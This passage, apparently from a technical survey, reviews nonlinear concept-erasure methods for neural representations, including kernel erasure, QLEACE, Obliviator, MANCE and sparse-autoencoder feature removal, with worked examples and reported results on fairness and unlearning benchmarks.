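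Other researchers constrain the readout instead of editing the vector. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) makes fairness a linear condition on a readout's weights in a kernel's feature space. In *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the most accurate readout in such a space whose average output is the same for every group. Their readout can also take the group label as an input. They show that closing half of the gap between the groups adds a quarter of the squared error that closing all of it would add.

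All four of these kernel papers appeared before LEACE, so none of them compares LEACE on x with LEACE on a longer vector.

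## Kernels, random features and the cost of nonlinear removal

Most published methods that expand a representation use nonlinear features to hide z from nonlinear predictors, whereas the aim in the previous section was to preserve task signal for a linear readout. Hiding z from nonlinear predictors is a stricter goal than linear guardedness, and achieving it usually removes more of the task signal.

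### Why stricter hiding costs more

To hide z from all predictors, an edit must make the edited vector statistically independent of z, which means that every function of the vector, not just every coordinate, has zero covariance with z. Any edit that does this also achieves linear guardedness, but the reverse isn't true. Among edits of a given kind, the best task score under independence therefore can't be higher than under linear guardedness, and it is often lower.

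Suppose y and z are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and one coordinate of the representation equals y when z = 1 and 2y when z = −1. Its sign gives y and its size gives z. The coordinate has zero covariance with z, so linear guardedness requires no edit. A projection could hide z from a nonlinear probe only by deleting the coordinate, which would also remove y. A nonlinear edit could output only the sign, which would hide z and keep y. The damage therefore depends on the kinds of edit a method allows as well as on how well it has to hide the concept.

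### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A kernel is a function of two inputs that equals the dot product of their expanded feature vectors, so one can use the features without computing them. When each input is a pair of numbers, the degree-2 polynomial kernel (γx·x′ + α)² corresponds to six features, while the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ|x − x′|²) corresponds to infinitely many.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the game behind RLACE. Both players use the vectors only through dot products, so a kernel can replace the dot products. Solving the kernelized game directly takes on the order of N⁴ steps for N examples, which is impractical when N exceeds a few hundred. The paper therefore uses the Nyström approximation to compute a small set of features whose dot products are close to the kernel's values, and solves the original linear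 game on those features.

The result is an edited list of features, not a vector of d numbers. To get such a vector, they trained a small neural network to turn x into a new vector whose features had to match the edited features of x and have no component along the deleted direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested kernel erasure by removing gender from GloVe and BERT representations. After linear erasure, kernel predictors still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. Kernel erasure stopped predictors that used the same kernel as the eraser, but predictors with other kernels could still recover gender. They concluded that fully erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept was still unsolved.

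For example, suppose half of class A is at −1 and half at 1, while three quarters of class B is at 0, an eighth at −2 and an eighth at 2. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither x nor x² covaries with the class, and an eraser with a degree-2 kernel removes nothing. But the classes share no values, so a predictor with a Gaussian kernel can separate them perfectly.

Shao and colleagues built a kernel version of SAL, called kSAL, which deletes the directions in feature space that covary most with z. Before the edit, predictors with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels identified gender in GloVe with 100%, 99.9% and 95.7% accuracy. After kSAL deleted two directions in each feature space, their accuracy fell to 50.2%, 44.5% and 50.2%. Nonlinear predictors could still identify gender after ordinary SAL deleted 30 directions.

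Removal did little damage to other tasks. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy stayed at 75% for the sentiment of tweets and 77% for professions in biographies. With the Gaussian kernel, profession accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, perhaps because the deletion pruned a set of features that was too rich for 15,000 training examples. But the gap in true positive rates between women and men widened from 0.23 to 0.31. These results are weak evidence that a concept can be hidden from nonlinear predictors with little damage to other tasks, because each eraser protects against only one kind of predictor. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could still exploit more complex relationships.

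### Erasing quadratic information

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* extends the theorem from *LEACE* to polynomial predictors, one degree at a time. If all classes have the same average for every product of up to N coordinates, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats the best constant guess on a convex loss. For cross-entropy, the converse also holds. When N = 2, the condition is that all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix.

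The paper's eraser, QLEACE, meets this condition while moving the vectors as little as possible. It uses the class label and applies a separate map to each class i:

x → Aᵢ(x − mᵢ) + m, with Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2)(Σᵢ^(1/2) S Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2).

Here mᵢ and Σᵢ are the mean and covariance matrix of class i, and m and S are the target mean and covariance shared by all classes. In one dimension, Aᵢ is the target standard deviation divided by that of class i, and the target is the average of the class standard deviations. If two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3, QLEACE stretches the first by a factor of 2 and shrinks the second by a third, so both end up at 2.

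Like Oracle LEACE, QLEACE can leave traces of the label. Pixel values, for example, lie in a fixed range, so all images start inside the same cube. After QLEACE, each class lies inside its own slanted box, and a flexible network can learn to tell the boxes apart. An approximate version, ALF-QLEACE, avoids this by applying the same projection to every input. It first applies LEACE, then deletes the directions along which a class's covariance differs most from the average. Some quadratic information remains. A third method adjusts the images by gradient descent, but it doesn't produce an eraser that works on new inputs.

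The paper tested these methods by erasing the class of an image from its pixels and then training networks to predict that class. It scored each network by the area under its learning curve, which plots the loss on validation images against the amount of training data. A higher score means slower learning. The table shows the scores for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient descent | QLEACE |
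|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning in every network, though only slightly in ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. QLEACE slowed the two simplest networks, MLP and LeNet, much more. But ConvNeXt V2 learned far faster from images edited with QLEACE than from the originals. In the two newer networks, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images, an effect the paper calls backfiring.

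ConvNeXt V2 learned faster after ALF-QLEACE than after LEACE alone, even though ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE first and can't add information about the label. One possible reason is that deleting directions with very unequal variances partly normalizes the data, but a test of this idea was inconclusive. The paper advises caution with all known quadratic erasers.

These experiments measure how well an edit hides z, not how much it harms a separate task. They show that a stronger guarantee against one family of predictors doesn't always make a concept harder to learn.

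### Obliviator, step by step

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for full independence. They point out that kernel versions of linear erasure remove z from the features of x, but an adversary can compute new features from the result. Their method, Obliviator, therefore tries to remove the covariance between z and features computed after the edit.

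The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so Obliviator approximates them with random Fourier features. Each one has the form

√(2/D)·cos(w·x + b),

where D is the number of features, w is a random vector with Gaussian entries, and b is a random angle. The dot product of two such feature lists approximates the Gaussian kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. Akbari and colleagues used 2,500 or 6,000 features in the first round and 1,500 in later rounds.

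The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two variables by summing the squared covariances between every feature of one and every feature of the other. With the full set of Gaussian features, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

Each round of Obliviator starts from the current vectors xᵢ, which in the first round are the original vectors x:

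1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to turn xᵢ into a new vector x′ that minimizes HSIC(x′, z) − τ₁HSIC(x′, x) − τ₂HSIC(x′, xᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(x′, y).
2. Compute random Fourier features of x′, and keep only the linear combinations that have zero covariance with the features of z.
3. Among these, find the combinations that covary most with xᵢ, x and y.
4. Use the values of the strongest combinations as the next vectors, xᵢ₊₁.

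The weights τ control how strongly training favors preserving information. Without labels for y, Obliviator omits the terms that involve it. The terms for x and xᵢ help even when task labels are available, because HSIC adds up many patterns of dependence and training can lose the weak ones. A pattern that is weak relative to y may be stronger relative to x.

Step 2 imposes LEACE's zero-covariance condition on a longer vector. Step 3 is an eigenvalue problem. If the columns of Q form an orthonormal basis for the combinations that step 2 keeps, the solutions v satisfy

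Qᵀ(C₁ᵀC₁ + τ₁C₂ᵀC₂ + τ₃C₃ᵀC₃)Qv = λv,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ contain the covariances of the features of x′ with those of xᵢ, x and y. (Steps 1 and 3 use different values for the weights.) The eigenvalue λ is the weighted sum of squared covariances that the combination captures. For the biographies with BERT, Akbari and colleagues kept every combination whose λ was at least 0.0001 times the largest.

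The rounds matter because training a single encoder without the other steps did not fully hide gender. With either one or four hidden layers, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then leveled off and oscillated.

The number of combinations determines the length of the output. At one stage of erasing gender from a fine-tuned BERT, Obliviator had reduced each biography to three numbers, from which probes predicted gender with about 60% accuracy and profession with about 85%. BERT can't use a vector this short, although a new classifier can. The three numbers also probably preserve little of what the original 768 contained about other properties.

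Two other methods try to make the whole distribution the same in every class. KRaM, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each concept class. LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), learns an orthogonal projection that minimizes the distance between the classes' average kernel features. The user chooses the projection's rank.

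### Task accuracy as the concept disappears

After each round, Akbari and colleagues measured task accuracy and how well probes could still predict the concept. The table shows four of the resulting curves for the tweet experiment, where the concept is dialect and the task is sentiment. The columns give the share of happy tweets in African American English, which is also the share of sad tweets in standard English. Obliviator had no sentiment labels in this test.

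| Probe accuracy on dialect | 50% (no correlation) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding most of the dialect information lowers sentiment accuracy by 0.9 points when dialect and sentiment are uncorrelated, and by 14.6 points when the correlation is strongest. Most of the 14.6-point loss occurs after probe accuracy has fallen to 75%.

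Linear erasure reduced accuracy much less on the same kind of data. When Shao and colleagues deleted two directions with SAL, sentiment accuracy stayed the same to the nearest percentage point at all four levels of correlation. At the strongest level, it was 72% before and after. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate papers, but the difference is large.

Some loss is unavoidable when the labels are correlated. In the last column, 80% of tweets in African American English are happy, compared with 20% of the others. If the vectors are independent of dialect, any classifier that uses them must label the same share t of each group as happy. Its error rate is then at least |0.8 − t| on the tweets in African American English and |t − 0.2| on the others, which averages at least 30%. Accuracy on this mix of tweets therefore can't exceed 70%.

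The paper offers another explanation, that a skewed sample biases the estimate of how strongly dialect and the vectors depend on each other. Both explanations suggest fitting the eraser on data with the same mix as the data it will be used on.

On BERT, Obliviator reduced probe accuracy for the concept to roughly chance in all three of the paper's main datasets. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 points above chance in fine-tuned BERT and 8 to 12 points above in frozen BERT. The last few points take the longest to remove. When erasing gender from frozen BERT without task labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce probe accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

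The loss of accuracy also varied by language model. When gender was erased, GPT-2 lost about as much profession accuracy as BERT at each level of erasure, while Llama 3.2 1B lost less. DeepSeek 7B lost only a little even when gender was fully hidden, provided that Obliviator had the profession labels.

Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. But no representation can avoid the loss caused by the correlation between gender and profession. The DeepSeek result covers only a task the eraser was trained to protect, so a later user with a different task might lose more.

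Full erasure made classifiers fairer. In the biographies, the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek. In the earlier LEACE experiment on biographies, the gap fell by only a fifth with a refitted classifier.

These tests also show why one type of probe isn't enough. Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs) with Gaussian kernels to predict gender, and reported the best accuracy of the ten. On the output of the single encoder with four hidden layers, the neural networks did no better than chance, but one of the SVMs was about 80% accurate. After the eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. They had failed earlier because the edited vectors were hard to learn from, even though the vectors still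 contained information about gender.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much information about x can survive if none about z does. It makes five assumptions:

- the eraser uses x but not z;
- x and the edited vector x′ can each take only finitely many values;
- z can take only finitely many values;
- no value of x occurs in two concept classes, so x determines z;
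- x has more possible values than z.

The limit, H(x | z) bits, appeared in the previous section. The proof uses mutual information I, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. Because x′ depends on z only through x, learning z adds nothing about x′ once x is known. Therefore

I(x′; x) = I(x′; x, z) = I(x′; z) + I(x′; x | z).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is at most H(x | z), and equals it only if x′ and z together determine x.

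Since x determines z, H(x | z) equals H(x) − H(z). Perfect erasure therefore removes at least as many bits as the label contains. If x has 1,024 equally likely values, it carries 10 bits, and erasing an evenly split binary concept leaves at most 9.

The paper also considers imperfect erasure. An eraser that keeps u bits about x must leak at least u − H(x | z) bits about z, which is at least one bit for each bit kept above the limit H(x | z). An eraser can keep u bits while leaking only a fraction u/H(x) of the information about z by outputting the original vector in that fraction of cases, chosen at random, and a blank in the rest. The leakage of the best possible eraser lies between these two bounds.

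The perfect-erasure limit is reachable if the values of x have the same list of probabilities in every class, in any order. Suppose class A is evenly split between values 1 and 2, and class B between values 3 and 4. Mapping 1 and 3 to one output and 2 and 4 to another hides the class and keeps one bit about x, which is the limit.

If the probabilities differ, perfect erasure requires randomness. Suppose class B instead has value 3 with probability 0.75 and value 4 with probability 0.25. To match class A's even split, the eraser can randomly send a third of the cases with value 3 to the second output. If the classes are equally common, the output keeps about 0.66 bits of information on x, compared with a limit of 0.91. Finding the least random way to match two distributions is NP-hard, but a fast approximation gets within 0.53 bits of the optimum.

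The limit measures information about x, which may not be the information a user needs. In the earlier example, x = y + 2z, where y and z are independent coin flips. An eraser can reach the limit by outputting either y or the product yz, since both are independent of z and carry one bit about x. But yz is also independent of y, so the perfect eraser that outputs it destroys all the task signal.

On artificial data, the paper's erasers reached the limit when the classes had equal probabilities. LEACE and INLP kept much of the information about x but leaked the concept, while KRaM hid it but lost much more information. The paper also erased gender from GloVe and religion from embeddings made by an OpenAI model. Its erasers leaked less than the other nonlinear methods and preserved a similar amount of information about the original vectors. These results have no guarantee, because the distributions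 were estimated from a limited sample.

### Edits that follow natural variation

Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, keeps the original number of dimensions. It is based on the hypothesis that the vectors a network produces from natural inputs lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Edits that stay on this manifold should do less damage to other properties.

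The method runs for 60 rounds. In each round, it does the following for every vector:

1. Take a nonlinear probe trained to predict z, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Look up the vector's nearest neighbors among the unedited vectors, and find the main directions in which they vary.
3. Project the probe's direction onto these, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbors vary more.
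4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving the vector by at most 10% of the average distance to its neighbors.

Every eight rounds, MANCE retrains the probe on the edited vectors, because a new probe may detect traces that the old one missed. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then deletes the two directions along which the classes' covariance matrices differ most.

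Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. The 39 text settings combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). The other 80 combined 40 facial attributes with the two sets of control attributes described earlier. The next table shows the average leakage in the text settings, in percentage points, when the edit may lower accuracy on a control task by at most 1 or 5 points. It also shows how many of the settings within the limit reached chance. IGBP is an earlier method that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each vector toward the probe's decision boundary.

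| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

MANCE++ hid the concept most completely, but it exceeded the 1-point limit in six settings, whereas LEACE exceeded it in only one. Gender was the hardest concept to hide because it is correlated with profession, the control task. With the 5-point limit, MANCE++ reduced gender-probe accuracy to chance in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. With the 1-point limit, MANCE++ succeeded in only three, so hiding gender from nonlinear probes usually lowered profession accuracy by more than one point.

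MANCE++'s advantage over Obliviator was larger on faces. With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within the 1-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes and Obliviator for 15. With the most correlated controls, the counts were 19 and 2. These differences are large, but each test used only 300 images, so attributes near the limit could easily fall on either side.

The paper's results for Obliviator are inconsistent. In the table above, all 39 text settings are within the 1-point limit, with an average leakage of 4.3 points. In another table, only 13 are within that limit, all of them at chance. Both tables are consistent with MANCE++ reaching chance in more settings than Obliviator, but the size of its advantage in average leakage is uncertain.

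The test without the manifold is also less clear because it removed both the restriction to natural directions and the separate limit on how far each vector can move. It used the same multiplier, 29.31, for every vector, which was the average in MANCE++. MANCE++ uses large multipliers only for vectors with a small component along the chosen direction, so the simpler version may have moved other vectors much too far. A fairer comparison would drop only the restriction on directions.

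Leakage may also be higher than reported, because Avitan and colleagues used only small neural networks as probes. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which exposed hidden information in the Obliviator experiments, would be a useful check. They didn't put the edited vectors back into the language models, so the effect on the models' output is unknown.

MANCE took about eight minutes to erase gender from one model, compared with 20 to 24 seconds for Obliviator and about 4 seconds for LEACE. For each new input, MANCE must also search the stored vectors for neighbors, whereas LEACE needs only a matrix multiplication and an added constant.

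## Removing a concept in the space of a sparse autoencoder

The expansions described so far use features chosen in advance, such as cubes or random cosines. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from the network's own vectors. It also has a decoder that turns the features back into d numbers, so the edited vector fits into the network.

### How the features separate

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes a long list of features h from x, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

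h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active for any input. The columns of W_D are the features' decoder directions, and x̂ is the constant b_D plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs on two language models, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features per SAE and about 20 to 1,000 active at a time.

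Because of the ReLU, the features can separate properties that share an axis. Take the opposite features A and B from Samanta and colleagues' small networks, and again suppose that each is present 10% of the time at strength 1. The network stores only t = B − A. An encoder with the two features

h_B = ReLU(t) and h_A = ReLU(−t)

rebuilds t exactly as h_B − h_A. Setting h_B to zero and decoding gives −1 when only A is present and 0 otherwise. A linear readout of this number explains 89% of the variance of A, whereas LEACE applied to t would leave nothing.

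### Why width reduces interference

Garg and colleagues' bound on linearly accessible features explains why features interfere less in a wider space. If x is a sum of features zⱼ times their representation vectors aⱼ, a probe bᵢ for feature i outputs

Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The term for i is the signal, and the others are interference. With k features active, each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ must be below about ε/k to guarantee an error below ε. Among m random unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap is on the order of √(log m/d), so d has to be about k² log m/ε². For a fixed set of features, quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the overlaps. Each feature has its own coordinate in the SAE's feature list, so zeroing one leaves the others unchanged.

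Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement of features can do much better. For a fixed ε, linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions. Unrestricted nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k), but each feature in an SAE's encoder is restricted to a linear probe with a constant and a ReLU. They show that adding the constant and the ReLU does not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. The ReLU helps separate two features that point in opposite directions, but it can't separate features that are packed arbitrarily densely.

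The theorem is about reading features and implies little about erasing a concept. It doesn't show that a trained SAE finds the right features, or that a concept such as gender is one of them. It also doesn't account for how often features occur together, so it implies nothing about the loss caused by correlations between them.

### The procedure

Removing a concept with an SAE takes four steps:

1. Encode x to get the features h.
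2. Select the features tied to the concept z.
3. Set them to zero, or multiply them by a chosen factor.
4. Decode the edited features.

The selection step has no agreed method. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, train a linear probe for the concept and score each feature by

(decoder direction · probe weights) × (mean strength with the concept − mean strength without it).

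For example, suppose increasing a feature's activation by 1 raises a gender probe's output by 2, and the activation averages 0.5 in biographies of women and 0.1 in biographies of men. The feature's score is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. The method removes the features with the highest scores.

Other ways of ranking features can select different sets. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares features that influence a model's output with features that correlate with demographic labels. Ranking by influence suits someone who wants to change the model's behavior. Ranking by correlation is closer to guardedness, because a probe can use any feature that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model uses it.

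### Keeping the reconstruction error out of the edit

Decoding replaces x with an approximation, even if one edits no features. This can do more damage than the removal itself. If an SAE fails to reproduce 10% of the variance of a 768-dimensional vector, decoding loses about 77 times as much variance as an average direction carries.

The remedy is to subtract only what the edit changes. If h̃ is the edited feature list, the new vector is

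x′ = x − W_D(h − h̃).

This equals the decoded h̃ plus the original error x − x̂. If no selected feature is active, x stays exactly as it was.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses this edit to remove objects from the output of an image generator. It ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on the object than on other objects. It then searches for the smallest set, up to 64 features, from which a classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it gets from all of them. Finally, it chooses a multiplier for these features. The multiplier can be negative, and is the weakest one that leaves at most 5% of previously detected image patches recognizable to a probe trained on the unedited vectors.

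A small set of features can be enough to predict a concept without containing every trace of it, just as a concept can remain readable after one good classifier's direction is deleted. Baker's second probe can detect traces in other features because it reads the full vector. But Baker trains it before the edit, so a new probe trained afterwards might still find the object. Baker also notes that later blocks and the text prompt can restore the object.

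*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a language model's token embeddings, using a sparse matrix factorization instead of an SAE, to remove knowledge of topics such as Harry Potter. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy after the edit was 45.8% on multiple-choice questions about the topic, where guessing gives 25%, and 85.4% on similar topics. Replacing the same embeddings with a mean vector left accuracy at 69.6% and 88.4%, so the targeted subtraction removed far more of the topic but lowered accuracy on similar topics by 3 points more. Subtracting more than the estimated contribution often worked better, which suggests that the selected features had missed part of the topic.

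Keeping the reconstruction error also keeps any part of the concept that it contains. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the features most aligned with a probe. This flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the SAE's reconstruction but almost none on the original vectors. For a fixed linear probe, subtracting the features' contributions shifts the output by the same amount in both cases, so the difference must come from the reconstruction error.

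### SAE features compared with neurons

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether removal is more selective in SAE features than in neurons, the original coordinates of x. They used Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 with five datasets covering parts of speech, named entities, news topics (AG News), emotions, and encyclopedia categories (DBpedia).

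They compared five ways to suppress a concept:

- **Full masking** sets the most active neurons or features for the concept to zero.
- **Range masking** suppresses them only when their value is within 2.5 standard deviations of their mean for the concept.
- **Adaptive dampening** also takes into account how far the value is from that mean.
- **AURA** weakens each neuron or feature by a fixed factor, based on how well it separates the concept from the others.
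- **APP** (Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities), their own method, weakens each value according to how likely it is to come from the concept.

APP multiplies a value by 1 − π, where π is the probability of the concept given that value, assuming that all concepts are equally common. For example, if there are two concepts and the value is three times as likely under the target concept as under the other, π = 0.75 and APP keeps a quarter of the value. APP leaves values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean unchanged, because the estimates are unreliable there.

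Selectivity in the table is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, in percentage points. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so a smaller rise is better. The SAE has about 65,000 features, with 93 active on average.

| Gemma-2-2B | Part of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, APP on neurons | 22.4 | 34.7 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
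| Selectivity, APP on features | 30.2 | 60.1 | 23.1 | 39.9 | 50.7 |
| Selectivity, full masking of neurons | 11.5 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 13.4 |
| Selectivity, full masking of features | 0.0 | 60.2 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
| Perplexity rise, APP on neurons | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity rise, APP on features | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity rise, full masking of neurons | 22.87 | 16.91 | 17.44 | 10.92 | 23.60 |
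| Perplexity rise, full masking of features | 1.71 | 4.76 | 5.46 | 3.89 | 3.05 |

APP did better on features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, which covered four SAEs, five datasets and two versions of the selectivity score (one based on accuracy and one on the model's confidence). AURA did better on features in all 40, but full masking did so in only 19. Features still respond to several concepts, so setting them to zero to remove one concept harms the others too. For parts of speech, all four classes shared 18% of the most active features in a smaller SAE, compared with 38% of neurons.

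APP raised perplexity the least of the five methods in every test on Gemma. But the table shows only the most favorable of the four SAEs. Across all four, APP raised perplexity more when applied to SAE features than to neurons in 14 of 20 cases. Using an SAE therefore made removal more selective, but often harmed the model's general predictions more.

Neurons are also a weak baseline because a concept direction usually mixes many coordinates, so editing coordinates one at a time does unnecessary damage. The evaluation shows that suppressing features works better than suppressing neurons, but not that it works better than removing a direction fitted to the concept. It doesn't test whether a new probe could recover the concept.

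### The removal tests in SAEBench

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes two based on concept removal.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe trained on biographies in which, say, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The probe learns gender along with profession. The test then zeroes the features most important to a separate gender probe, and measures profession accuracy on a balanced set. The score is

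(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on profession alone − accuracy before).

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the clean probe reaches 95%, the score is 20/35, or 0.57.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one probe per class and zeroes the features most important to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other probes' accuracy.

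Both tests add the reconstruction error back and measure the effect on frozen readouts. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which also uses SCR, specifies that the biased probe keeps its old weights. A high score therefore shows that the edit stopped one probe from relying on gender, but it does not show that a newly trained probe would fail to detect gender.

For most kinds of SAE, SCR scores fell as the number of features grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Deleting a fixed number of features would then remove less of the concept, but the decline persisted when they varied that number from 5 to 500. Scores for the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with width instead.

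Another possible cause is feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them but not on the rest, because more specific features encode the first letter there instead. Zeroing the main feature leaves the letter readable in those remaining words. Absorption also got worse as width increased for most kinds of SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on the removal scores. Chanin tested them on artificial vectors built from 16,384 known features, and included a perfect SAE that returned the exact values of the first 4,096. With ten deletions, this SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on SCR. With 500 deletions, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to get lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). A good SAE probably stores the unwanted concept in a few features, so most of the 500 deletions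 remove other concepts.

On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either test. The reported decline of SCR with width is therefore weak evidence that wider SAEs are worse, although the absorption results, which the audit did not cover, also worsen with width.

### Comparisons with deleting a direction

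SCR and TPP compare SAEs with each other. The evidence on whether zeroing features does less damage than a projection is more limited, and so far it does not favor zeroing.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, removed gender from the image embeddings of CLIP, a vision-language model. They selected the SAE features whose values differed most between men and women. They either zeroed those features or combined their encoder or decoder weights into a single axis and projected it out. The table shows results on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize hair color. Gender skew is how far the shares of men and women in search results diverge from their shares in the whole dataset.

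| Edit | Gender skew (lower is better) | Worst-group AUROC for hair color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zero the selected features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out one axis (decoder weights) | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out one axis (encoder weights) | 0.035 | 0.629 |

Zeroing the features and projecting out the decoder axis reduced the skew by similar amounts, but zeroing lowered AUROC more than twice as much. Projecting out the encoder axis reduced the skew more than zeroing did and lowered AUROC less. A likely reason for the larger drop in AUROC from zeroing is that a feature that differs between men and women can also carry information about hair, and zeroing the feature removes all of that information.

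The choice of features also matters. When Bărbălau and colleagues instead zeroed features chosen with a linear probe, the skew rose to 0.260, more than twice its original value. They also adjusted the encoder axis to protect the task, which kept AUROC at 0.752 but left a skew of 0.079.

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) uses an SAE to choose directions without labels for the unwanted property, then removes them with LEACE. Random directions worked much worse, even when the edit moved the vectors equally far, but the SAE's directions did not consistently beat an equally broad deletion of principal components. The choice of subspace mattered more than the use of LEACE to remove it. An SAE may therefore help when nobody has labeled the concept. When labels exist, LEACE can use them to compute the directions to delete, and the paper uses that version as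 its reference for linear erasure.

### Why zeroing features doesn't guarantee guardedness

Zeroing a set of features deletes their axes from h. By the theorem in *LEACE*, this guards z only if every remaining feature has zero covariance with z. If profession and gender correlate at 0.3, and each has its own perfect feature, zeroing the gender feature leaves profession intact, but a linear probe can still explain 9% of the variance of gender. To hide gender completely, the profession feature would have to be zeroed too. JSE similarly keeps the task features but does not guard the concept.

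Removing a concept can leave some information about it even when the concepts are independent. In the example with opposite features, zeroing h_B leaves a number that still explains about 1% of the variance of B. The number is −1 only when A is present without B, so a value of −1 implies that B is absent.

Applying LEACE to the two features instead, and then decoding, removes that trace, because the decoder is linear and so preserves guardedness. A readout of the decoded number still explains 88% of the variance of A, one percentage point less than after zeroing. But with a real SAE, adding the reconstruction error back can make the concept readable again if the error covaries with z. One could apply LEACE again to the final vector, but this deletes another direction. In the example, deleting a direction would leave nothing of A, because the decoded vector has only one coordinate.
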